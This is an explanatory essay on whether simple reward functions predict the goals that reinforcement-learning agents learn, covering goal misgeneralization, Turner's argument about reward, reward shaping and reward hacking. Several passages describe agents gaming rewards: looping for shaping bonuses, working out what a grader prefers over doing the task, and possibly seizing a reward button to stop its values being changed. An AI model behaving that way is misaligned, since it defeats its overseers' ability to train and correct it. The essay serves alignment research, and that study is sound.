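# Does a Simple Reward Function Predict the Goals a Trained Agent Learns?

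## The claim and how it could be tested

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, that is higher when the agent does better by a chosen standard. Training adjusts the agent so that behavior that led to more reward happens more often. This kind of training has produced programs that play Go and Atari games at superhuman level, and developers of language models use it too. Designers choose the rule that assigns the reward, but they can't directly choose what the trained agent will pursue in situations that weren't in its training, so they want to predict it. Some propose that the simpler the reward rule is, the better designers can predict what the agent will pursue. This claim has no standard statement, though several writers on AI safety come close to it.

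Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, sets out the standard vocabulary. A policy is the agent's mapping from what it observes to what it does; in current systems it is usually a neural network. The reward function, $R(s,a)$, assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, such as one game or one conversation, after which a new run begins. The aim of training is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward over an episode:

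$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

$V_\pi$ is the value function, the total reward expected from following the policy $\pi$ from a given state onward. Designers often discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for about 0.86.

Textbooks tend not to distinguish the reward from the agent's goal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent", and Murphy writes that the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the highest expected reward. These statements are fine as descriptions of the problem the designer has posed, but predicting that the trained network will have that goal is a substantial further claim. Training produces a set of weights that led to high-scoring behavior in the situations that happened to come up.

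What the designer wants, what the reward function scores, and what the agent ends up pursuing are three different things. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates a gap between the first two by comparing a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. A designer wants the first and fears the second, but they are the same penalty because the reward function can only respond to lies that somebody catches. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call a reward misspecified to the extent that it departs from the designer's actual preferences.

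The other gap is between what the reward function scores and what the agent pursues, and it can appear even when every reward was correct. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, agents that had learned to collect a coin at the end of each level kept running to the end after experimenters moved the coin. This is usually called goal misgeneralization. The agent still acts competently in the new situation, but it pursues something other than the intended goal.

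### Three ways for a reward to be simple

A reward function can be simple in the sense that it has a short description length, meaning it takes few bits to state in a given language. Byrnes points out that the reward function is a tiny part of an agent's source code but has a massive influence on the result. A program like AlphaZero gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing. If the two signs were swapped, training would produce an expert at losing.

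But the words "in a given language" matter a great deal, because a goal that is short in English may not be short as a reward function. Murphy describes how researchers wanted to reward an agent in the video game Minecraft for following the six-word instruction "Shear the sheep to obtain wool." They had no access to the game's underlying state, and even with access, it can be hard to tell from a single moment whether the agent has done the job. They ended up training a neural network on a large collection of videos with text, and used it to judge how well the last several frames matched the instruction.

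A reward can also be simple because it has few terms and is seldom given. Murphy calls a reward sparse if it is zero for almost all states and actions. An example is a single point for winning a match, with nothing for passing or running. Sparse rewards are easy to specify but hard to learn from, because the learner may go a long time without receiving one. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping.

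In the remaining sense, a reward is simple if it depends on a salient feature, meaning one that the agent easily perceives and comes to act on. Features that look equally plain to a person can differ in salience to the agent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to fetch colored shapes in mazes and found that shape generally guided the agents' later choices more than color did, even though a description such as "fetch the red cross" uses one word for each.

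One example can distinguish the three senses. Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of 1 for touching a diamond and 0 otherwise, in a simulated room where diamonds are few and nothing else glitters. This reward is short, since the rule takes only one line of code when the simulator keeps a list of objects and their types. It is also sparse, because the agent rarely receives it, and salient, because the feature it depends on is conspicuous.

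The advice to "use a simple reward" means something different after each of three separate changes to this set-up. First, if the room also contains glass copies that look exactly like diamonds through the agent's camera, the code stays the same and rewards are as rare as before, but the agent can no longer see which objects earn them. Second, if the set-up moves to a real workshop, there is no list of objects, so somebody has to build a diamond detector. The reward function then grows from one line to perhaps millions of numbers, although diamonds are as easy to notice as before. Third, if the simulator adds a small reward for each step toward the nearest diamond, the reward function gains a term and gives rewards constantly, but the link between diamonds and reward probably becomes easier to learn.

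### A weak reading and a strong one

The claim also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that simple reward functions match the designer's intentions better, because a rule with one term gives the designer fewer chances to make a mistake than a rule with thirty. The strong reading is about whether the agent learns to pursue what the reward function scores. It holds that someone who knows the reward function can predict the agent's choices in new situations, and can predict them better when the function is simple.

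Neither reading implies the other. Even if a reward has no mistakes, the agent might still learn any of several goals. A thoroughly bad reward might also produce an agent whose goals are as easy to guess as an addict's. So evidence that simple rewards have fewer bugs is not, by itself, evidence that they make agents predictable.

Alex Turner is among those who come close to the strong reading. His *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* sketches how "basic reward signals" might produce an AI that values diamonds, though he offers this as a plausible story rather than a confident forecast. Byrnes expects in *Reward button alignment* that a certain kind of agent, if rewarded through a physical button, would come to want the button pressed, but he adds that generalization to unfamiliar situations is always hard to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky disagrees in *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers published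 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he denies that optimizing for even a very exact and very simple target produces a system that pursues that target.

### What counts as a learned goal

Watching the agent during training will not show which goal it pursues. If every shiny stone in the training room was a diamond, an agent that pursues diamonds and an agent that pursues shiny things take the same path every time. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that agents that behave almost identically in training can later produce radically different outcomes, depending on what motivated their behavior.

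A usable definition of an agent's learned goal has to cover cases where features that occurred together in training appear separately. The goal is what the agent competently steers toward in those cases. One could test the diamond agent by placing it halfway between a dull, uncut diamond and a piece of polished glass and seeing which it moves toward. A single choice wouldn't identify the goal, because an agent that heads for the glass may be after shininess, transparency, or smooth surfaces. Telling these apart takes further pairs of objects.

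Designers worry that an agent will learn a proxy goal, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines as a reward function under which the best behavior resembles the best behavior under the true goal in most training situations but differs radically in some novel ones. The glass-lover has a proxy goal. The word "competently" in the definition of a learned goal excludes agents that break. An agent that bumps into walls in a new room has failed to generalize its skills, and its collisions are not evidence of a goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also requires, in its formal definition of goal misgeneralization, that the agent be capable in both its training environment and the new one.

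All of this is about behavior, and researchers disagree over how much internal structure to assume behind it. Ngo and colleagues study agents that plan toward internally represented goals, meaning agents that consistently choose actions by predicting whether they will lead to favored outcomes. A goal is comparatively easy to locate in systems that have separate parts for predicting consequences and for scoring them. Ngo and colleagues call it an important open question whether a single network trained without such parts does something equivalent in its weights, though they cite studies that found parts of this machinery. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* instead treats a motivation purely as a model of the AI's inputs and outputs, without assuming that anything inside the AI is structured like a motivation. On that view, even "the code should have a closing bracket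 after an opening bracket" can be a motivation.

The behavioral definition works for both camps, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent's choices in new situations are consistent enough to be called a "goal". They might be just a collection of reflexes. Brown and Young tested for this consistency.

Their agents learned to navigate small mazes, seeing only an image of the maze, with +1 for reaching a goal object of a fixed color and shape and −0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one goal object, others on one and then another. Afterward Brown and Young put each agent into mazes with two objects, for all 276 pairs that 24 objects allow, including a color and two shapes that had never served as goals. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Then they gave each object a score for each agent,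 on the assumption that

$$P(\text{agent picks } A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores that they fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time, where coin-flipping would get half. Training had put no pressure on the agents to be consistent about such pairs, so this is a fairly striking amount of order. It supports talk of preferences in these agents. It does not yet support the strong reading, because the scores came from watching the very agent whose choices they predicted.

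### The forecasting test

The strong reading needs a harder test. A forecaster receives a description of the reward function, the environments, the type of network and learning algorithm, and any earlier training. Before seeing how the agent behaves in new situations, the forecaster writes down how likely it is to make each choice when features that occurred together in training no longer do. Somebody then runs the agent and compares the forecast's accuracy with that of a baseline prediction made without the description. If the claim is right, forecasts should beat the baseline, and by more when the reward is simpler.

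Brown and Young ran a test close to this one, trying to predict the choices of 298 maze agents from a record of what each had trained on. Their method replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for how much the agent values each color or shape. It simulates training as a series of small adjustments to those numbers that make the goal object more attractive. A table of 55 constants determines how strongly each feature responds and how much the value of one feature carries over to another. Two more constants set the starting values and how single-mindedly agents pursue their training goal. All 298 agents share the same 57 constants.

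They measured the error of a forecast by its divergence from what the agent did,

$$D = \sum_i \hat{p}_i \ln\frac{\hat{p}_i}{p_i}$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the observed frequency of outcome $i$ and $p_i$ the forecast probability. Say an agent goes to the cross in all 100 episodes. A baseline that gives equal chances to the cross, the other object and neither has an error of $\ln 3$, about 1.10. A forecast of 80% for the cross has an error of about 0.22, and a perfect forecast has an error of zero.

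Brown and Young's method had a lower error than the equal-chances baseline, and lower than four altered versions of itself, in each of four evaluations. In one they left out a quarter of the training histories when fitting the constants and forecast the agents from those. In another they fitted the constants only to agents with a single training goal and forecast the agents with two in sequence. A version that looked only at the most recent goal did worse, so an agent's earlier training belongs in the description. (A version that knew all the goals but ignored their order did almost as well as the full method.)

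This is good evidence that learned goals can be forecast in a small world, but it doesn't establish that a simple reward function predicts them. The baseline, which gives every outcome an equal chance, is easy to beat. Agents trained for millions of steps to fetch things will usually fetch something, so a forecaster could beat the baseline just by giving "neither" a low probability. A harder baseline would be a forecast from someone who knows the mazes and the network but not the reward.

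The forecast also relies on the 57 constants, which came from observing other agents of the same kind. Someone who knows only that the agent was rewarded for reaching a red cross can't tell whether it will prefer a black cross or a red ring. Predicting that takes experience of which features most influence these networks. The more the forecast depends on such experience, the less of its accuracy can be attributed to the reward.

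Finally, the rewards in these mazes all gave a point for reaching a particular object and deducted a small amount for each step before that. They differed in which object earned the point, and so in salience, but hardly at all in length or number of terms. Such an experiment can test whether an agent's goals are predictable. Testing whether simplicity makes them predictable would require keeping the network and mazes fixed, making the reward longer or more complicated, and checking whether the predictions get worse.

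## What a reward signal changes during training

Training changes an agent's weights, so a longer reward function can make the agent harder to predict only through its effect on those weights. In policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of training methods, one can work out by hand how a reward changes the weights.

### One update, step by step

A policy network gives each available action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Say an agent stands at a fork, with a diamond down the left path and nothing down the right. Going left and going right both have a score of 0, so the agent takes each path with probability 0.5.

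The agent picks a direction at random using these probabilities and happens to go left. The reward function returns 1. The training program then subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the agent gets on average from this spot. Left pays 1 and right pays 0, so the baseline is 0.5. Finally, the program changes the weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

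The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. The reward $R$ minus the baseline $b$ is the advantage, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with human ratings, describes as measuring how good an action is relative to average.

To get a number out of this, treat the two scores themselves as the weights and set the learning rate to 1. The last factor is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the left score and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the right score. Multiplying by the advantage of 0.5 raises the left score to 0.25 and lowers the right score to −0.25. Softmax depends only on the gap between the scores, which is now 0.5, so the new probability of going left is

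$$\pi(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.62$$

If the agent had gone right, it would have received 0, which is 0.5 below the baseline. The program would have made going right less likely, again raising the probability of going left to 0.62. Without a baseline, going left would have raised that probability to 0.73, and going right would have changed nothing. The scores move by the same amount on average with or without the baseline, but the baseline reduces noise. It also makes the absolute size of the rewards irrelevant in this example. With payoffs of 11 and 10 and a baseline of 10.5, the probability of going left would still be 0.62.

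Real episodes have many steps. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, gives every action in an episode credit for the episode's total reward $R(\tau)$, and on average it moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(R(\tau)-b\big)\right]$$

This is a crude form of credit assignment, which means attributing a reward to particular earlier events. If the agent turns in a circle on its way to the diamond, circling becomes more likely too. Over many episodes this error mostly cancels out, because the agent also circles in episodes that go badly. Newer methods refine the same idea. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the algorithms for language models differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they keep the updates stable. PPO, the most complex one it covers, trains a second network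 to estimate how good each action was.

In all of these methods, the reward function supplies only numbers. The training program doesn't use the rule that produced them or calculate how they would change if the situation were slightly different, so it would produce the same agent if someone typed in the same numbers by hand.

The updates also shrink as the agent succeeds. Once it goes left 99% of the time, the baseline has risen to 0.99, and another trip to the left moves each score by 0.0001 instead of 0.25. An agent that nearly always reaches the diamond therefore gets almost no further correction, whether it pursues diamonds or anything shiny.

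### Why the length of the rule has no effect of its own

Suppose a designer trains the diamond agent twice from the same random seed, so both runs have the same initial weights and random draws. In one run, the reward function is a single line that gives 1 for touching a diamond. In the other, it is a thousand lines long and also gives 1 for touching a diamond, but it subtracts 1,000 if the diamond is under water, gives 5 for rubies, and has many other exceptions. The training room has no water or rubies, and none of the other exceptions ever applies.

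Both agents start with the same weights and the same random draw, so they take the same first action and end up in the same situation, where the two reward functions return the same number. The training program therefore makes the same change to both sets of weights, and both agents take the same second action. The same happens at every later step. At the end of training the two networks have identical weights, so they will also behave identically in a flooded room, where the two reward functions differ by 1,000 points per diamond.

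For two reward functions to have the same effect on training, they have to agree only on situations that come up in the actual run, including the agent's failed attempts. If the agent plans by scoring imagined situations, they have to agree on those too. Training must use only the numbers the functions return in these situations, and the agent must be unable to read the reward rule itself. In a system spread over many machines, a slow reward function could change the order in which results arrive, but that would be a side effect of the engineering.

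So the length of a reward function's code has no effect of its own. Training would produce the same agent if the single line were replaced with a billion-row table listing every situation the agent visited and the reward it got there. A forecaster would still prefer the single line, because "touch a diamond" suggests a guess about what the agent will do in other situations. But the network never received that line, and whether the guess is right depends on how the network generalizes.

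Simplicity can still predict goals through its correlation with other properties. Short rules may contain fewer mistakes, or depend on features that networks learn easily. They may also produce a more regular pattern of rewards in the situations the agent visits. This pattern can affect learning, but it is a property of the rewards the agent received and can be hard to infer from the code. The thousand-line function above produced a pattern that one line could have matched. Conversely, a designer could write one line that gives a reward of 1 whenever a scrambling function, applied to the camera image, returns an even number. An agent could at best memorize which images were rewarded, because it could not use what it saw to predict the reward for a new image.

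Brown and Young's maze experiments did not test what happens when the reward function gets longer while everything else stays fixed. In such a test, adding only clauses that never apply would make no difference, and the experimenters could know this in advance. Adding clauses that do apply would change the rewards as well as the function's length, so the experimenters would also need a comparison in which the rewards change about as much but the function stays short.

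Careful wording of a reward function also has limits. The clause about underwater diamonds may express something the designer wants, but it had no influence on the agent, and a larger reward wouldn't have changed that. In Alex Turner's example, an agent has learned to collect raspberries for a reward of 1 and could get 100 for a blueberry at the end of a maze. If the agent never enters the maze, no update ever uses the 100.

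### Turner's case that reward is not the goal

Turner drew broader conclusions from the same mechanism in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he argued against the expectation that very capable agents trained with reward will end up pursuing reward itself. Writers on AI safety were still citing the essay in 2026.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. A reward optimizer would rather have the button pressed with the trash still on the floor than clear the floor and get no button press. He adds that an agent can qualify even if it doesn't explicitly represent reward. The definition is therefore behavioral, like the definition of a learned goal.

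In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which is a narrower scope than its title suggests. These methods adjust the policy directly and are called model-free because they don't use a separate model to predict the consequences of actions. The note excludes agents built to search for high-reward plans.

Turner argues that reward is not by definition the trained agent's goal, that reward functions do not represent goals, and that trained systems will not mainly seek reward. Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

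Turner's argument about definitions is a reply to the textbook habit of equating reward with the agent's goal. One reader objected that a system that doesn't optimize reward isn't a reinforcement learning agent. Turner answered that the policy-gradient formula makes actions more likely in the situations where they led to reward, but doesn't require the resulting network to represent reward or to choose anything for the sake of it. Throwing away the robot's button after training wouldn't change the robot's weights.

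This much seems right, and few of the essay's critics dispute it, but several object to the title. They point out that "the optimization target" could mean what the training algorithm increases or what the trained policy pursues. The training algorithm does increase reward, at least approximately. Similarly, one can say that evolution favors genetic fitness without implying that any animal is trying to be fit.

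This ambiguity has caused public confusion at least once. Turner challenged the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio after a talk in which, by Turner's account, Bengio said that training produces reward maximizers. A commenter on the essay suggested that Bengio had meant only that the training setup searches for a policy with high reward. Turner replied that the slides were about how trained policies would behave outside training. Whatever Bengio meant, these are different claims, and only the one about the training setup follows from the formula. In a review posted under the essay, Olli Järviniemi makes probably the best case for the essay, which is that some people do treat reward-seeking as true by definition, when it is a substantial claim that needs an argument.

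The reward function still helps a forecaster, because a well-trained policy has to score well in training, and that rules out many policies. Suppose an episode gives a reward of 1 if the agent reaches a diamond and 0 otherwise, and the trained policy averages 0.99. It fails in only one training episode out of a hundred, so anyone who knows the reward function can predict what the agent will do in rooms like the training rooms. The prediction is weaker for unusual rooms. If one training room in a thousand has a diamond behind a curtain, a policy that always fails there loses only 0.001 of its average score. The score doesn't depend on what the policy would do in rooms that never came up in training.

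Some theorems show that certain learning algorithms eventually find the best policy for a reward function in every situation, whatever the agent was initially inclined to do. Turner points out that if people learned this way and drugs on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, everyone would eventually make the trip. But the theorems require the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, which a robot can't do because some actions would destroy it. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to capable agents in the real world "even in spirit". His conclusion may be too strong for a simulated game, where an agent can die repeatedly, but it holds for the diamond behind the curtain if the agent never looks there.

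### Whether a reward function expresses a goal

Turner's claim about what reward functions represent conflicts with a standard assumption in the field. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) calls this assumption the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a reward signal. On this view, a designer who gives 10 points for clean dishes and 3 for a swept floor has stated how much each is worth.

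Turner thinks of the reward numbers as a reinforcement schedule, a plan for which behavior to strengthen and when. His best example is reward shaping, since a designer who rewards a robot a little for each step toward the trash doesn't value the steps themselves. The worked example also supports his view. Rewards of 11 and 10 had the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0, because the effect depended on how each reward compared with the baseline at that moment.

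The two views conflict less than they appear to. The reward hypothesis is about whether a designer can write a goal down as a reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* studies this with a thought experiment about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob, and distinguishes the task Alice has in mind from the reward she uses to convey it. Even if Alice could express every task she cares about in rewards, Bob might still learn something else from them. In the discussion of Turner's essay, a researcher who had worked on an earlier account of learned goals made a similar point. He was happy to keep calling the reward function an "objective", and he saw no difference between his picture of training and Turner's once both accepted that reward works by strengthening computations.

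So Turner's claim is a valid warning about what the network receives, but it doesn't justify a general ban on treating reward functions as statements of goals, because designers can and do write them to state goals.

Turner's practical advice is also open to dispute. He tells designers to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximize, and to ask which rewards would build good ways of thinking into the agent. A critic replied that improving the reward function is still one of the few good ways to do that. Turner answered that he had little idea how to improve a reward function for this purpose, because he didn't know which rewards lead to which ways of thinking. This is a difficulty for the strong reading of the simplicity claim, because anyone predicting an agent's goals from its reward function would need that knowledge.

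### Whether trained systems will mainly seek reward

Turner also predicts in *Reward is not the optimization target* that deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that value reward above everything else, but allows that they may value it somewhat.

Turner's argument begins with credit assignment. While the robot picks up trash, its network presumably processes information about trash, cans and its own gripper. These computations led to the reward, so training strengthens them. A computation such as "this will get the button pressed" gets stronger only if it was active and helped to produce the action. Turner compares it to a thought about the color of the walls. Nobody expects a robot that works in a blue room to develop a desire for blue walls, even though that desire would fit the rewards.

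An early version of the essay also implied that an agent that doesn't already think about reward can't become a reward optimizer, because training would have nothing to strengthen. A critic asked how, by that reasoning, the language model GPT-3 could have started to represent the meanings of words. Training does create computations that weren't there at the start. For example, it can turn a network with random weights into an image classifier. Turner revised the text in November 2022 and now says only that the path to reward-seeking is most direct when the agent already makes some decisions because of reward.

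Turner also argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want high reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. He cites evolution as a counterexample to the general inference that agents want what they were selected for, because it selected for genetic fitness but produced creatures that mostly pursue other things.

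The most serious reply is that the selection isn't quite equal, because real rewards contain errors. A human rater sometimes prefers a wrong answer that sounds good, so an agent that works out what the rater will like can score slightly higher than one that simply does the task. The critic who raised this expected training to favor the reward-focused agent over time. He added that this wouldn't require unusual exploration, because the small differences between reward and task turn up in ordinary training.

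Extending the worked example shows what each side relies on. Suppose the two actions at the fork are now two strategies, and the learning rate is unchanged. Doing the task earns 0.98 on average, and working out what the grader rewards earns 1.00. If the agent already uses the reward-focused strategy half the time, it will use it 99% of the time after about 2,700 updates of average size. If it starts out using that strategy one time in a million, reaching 99% takes about 25 million updates, and it never learns the strategy if it never uses it.

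Both sides are partly right. A strategy that earns slightly more reward does eventually become dominant, but how long that takes depends heavily on how often the agent already uses it. The example exaggerates the difficulty, because a real network doesn't store its strategies separately and might reach a reward-focused one through small changes to something it already does. The example also shows why language models are a harder case for Turner, as he later accepted, because they have read about rewards and graders before this kind of training begins.

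Turner also argues that an agent clever enough to understand the button would leave it alone. A robot that cares about clearing trash, for example, would foresee that pressing the button would make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to clear trash. This may be right, but the argument requires an agent with considerable foresight and an already settled goal, and a policy-gradient update guarantees neither. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that the agent might still seize the button to stop anyone from using it to change its values.

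Another objection is that selection also happens across training runs. Researchers publish and reuse the methods that score well and abandon the rest, so the field as a whole is searching for methods that produce reward-maximizing policies, even if no single update is aimed at producing one. The objector guessed that a policy trained with Dreamer, a powerful general-purpose method, would look more like a reward maximizer than the less heavily optimized agents in earlier maze experiments. Turner thought this selection pressure was probably too weak to make policies care about reward. The pressure does favor high scores, but only on the tests that researchers run. If two reward functions agree on every situation in those tests, researchers will choose the same methods under both.

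However, researchers value methods that work across many tasks, and variety can make it useful for a policy to keep track of reward. The writer Gwern gives an example in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion from 2024. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the experimenter occasionally swaps them. A simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to choose the left lever. After a swap, it keeps choosing left until further training slowly reverses the habit. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can be trained in the same way but with the history of its past rewards as input. After a swap, it chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times before switching, with no change to its weights.

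Restricting Turner's prediction to policy-gradient methods is not enough by itself to support it, because the same update rule produced a fixed habit in one network and a search for reward in the other. The network that searches for reward is not quite a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the levers involve no task apart from getting reward, so the agent never has to choose between a task and reward. The prediction holds up best for agents that can't observe their rewards and have no prior knowledge of them, and it is much less secure for other agents.

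Both networks in Gwern's example trained on the same two rules, one that gives a reward of 1 for the left lever and one that gives 1 for the right. These are about as simple as reward functions get. To predict which lever the simple network will choose, a forecaster needs to know which rule was in force when training stopped. That isn't enough for the recurrent network, because its choice depends on the rewards it receives afterward.

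## How simple rewards reduce errors in the reward itself

Researchers who checked published reward functions by hand have produced some of the best evidence for the weak reading, that short reward functions contain fewer mistakes.

### Checking a reward by hand

In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes a way to check a reward function without any training. The check uses two outcomes where everyone would agree which is better, and compares the total reward for each. Suppose a self-driving car gets +1 for each stretch of road it covers and −1 for crashing. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes gets 3 in total, while a car that stays parked gets 0, so the crash earns more reward. Knox and his colleagues ran this check on nine published reward functions for autonomous driving, and seven gave the crash a higher total than staying parked.

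A reward is easiest to check when its total has a plain meaning. If an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, its total is minus the number of steps it took. If it gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, its expected total is its probability of winning. One of the driving rewards instead adds up five weighted terms, including changes in speed, collision damage and overlap with the sidewalk, so it is hard to tell at a glance which drives score well.

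A short reward can still be wrong. A reward of 1 for each step toward the goal and 0 for any other step is about as short as −1 per step, but an agent could collect it forever by stepping back and forth. A reward can also rank outcomes correctly and still be wrong. In one of Knox's examples, reaching the destination is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, which makes driving better than staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. When a reward is short, though, someone can find such a mistake with a line of arithmetic.

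### Rewards for progress

Knox advises specifying how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. This rules out most reward shaping, but 13 of the 19 driving papers he and his colleagues reviewed used it.

Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a small example of how shaping goes wrong. Four positions lie in a row, with a goal beyond the fourth. Every step earns −1, except the last step, onto the goal, which earns 100. From the first position, the direct route earns −3 + 100 = 97. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step to the right between positions. Each of these steps then earns 2, while a step to the left still earns −1, so an agent that steps right and then left is back where it started with 1 more point. The direct route earns 106, but the agent can always earn more by going back and forth a few more times first, so if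 episodes have no time limit, it has no reason ever to finish.

Discounting can hide the error, so a designer who tested the shaped reward only with a discount factor of 0.99 would miss it. At 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and going straight to the goal is worth about 103, so the best policy still heads for the goal. At 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and the goal about 106.

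Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids these loops. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

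$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the example, let the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, let the goal have a potential of 0, and ignore discounting. A step right still earns a bonus of 3, but a step left now costs an extra 3. Going right and then left earns 2 − 4 = −2, exactly what it cost before shaping. The step onto the goal earns 100 − 9 = 91, which takes back the 9 points the agent got in advance, so the direct route again earns 97.

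To see why this works in general, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than this kind of shaping or rescaling the reward can make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

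This result is a problem for the weak reading. The potential can be as complicated as the designer likes, even a neural network with millions of weights, and adding it introduces no error about which policy is best, while the single line of code that adds 3 points for moving right does. Similarly, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a shaped reward whose "reward bugs" led to poor behavior, and a second reward that used the same subgoals and fixed the problem.

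But the theorem is about the best policy, which a trained network may not have learned. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect on every update as starting with different estimates of future reward. The potential therefore acts like an initial guess that experience can correct. If training stops early, the agent may keep some of that guess.

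### Means mistaken for ends

Ordinary shaping rewards the agent for a means to what the designer wants. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small amount of this can ruin a reward, using an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives a reward of 0 and is hard to leave. When it leaves, it reaches an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay, or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward, and then return to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

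Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. If the designer gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress, a full round earns 21, or 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The best policy under this reward is to go there and stay. Under the true reward, that policy averages −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment.

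Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as mixing the true reward with the value function, which measures the future reward expected from each state. They prove that any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, has this effect if the reward at the goal is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The proof covers only their example, but they expect similar problems wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily stay in states with high value but low reward.

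The value function is also an ideal potential for reward shaping, and Klassen points out that shaping with it makes learning easy. Potential-based shaping rewards changes in value, so an agent gains nothing by staying put. A mixed reward, however, rewards the agent at every step it stays in the same promising state.

A designer who writes the reward by hand can avoid the mistake by leaving out the intermediate state, which is an advantage of simple rewards. This is harder when an algorithm learns the reward from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps by how promising the results are, a standard learning method will produce the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. They cite an earlier experiment with the Atari game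 Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there.

### What a short reward leaves out

Leaving terms out of a reward causes errors too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total proxy reward but lowers the expected total true reward. In its example, a person wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values each clean room at 1. If the proxy covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the person would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy covers the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy total and lower the true total.

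That holds as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Most trained policies choose actions with some probability, and then the second proxy fails as well. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5. One that cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time scores only 0.4, though its true value is 1.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can be random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

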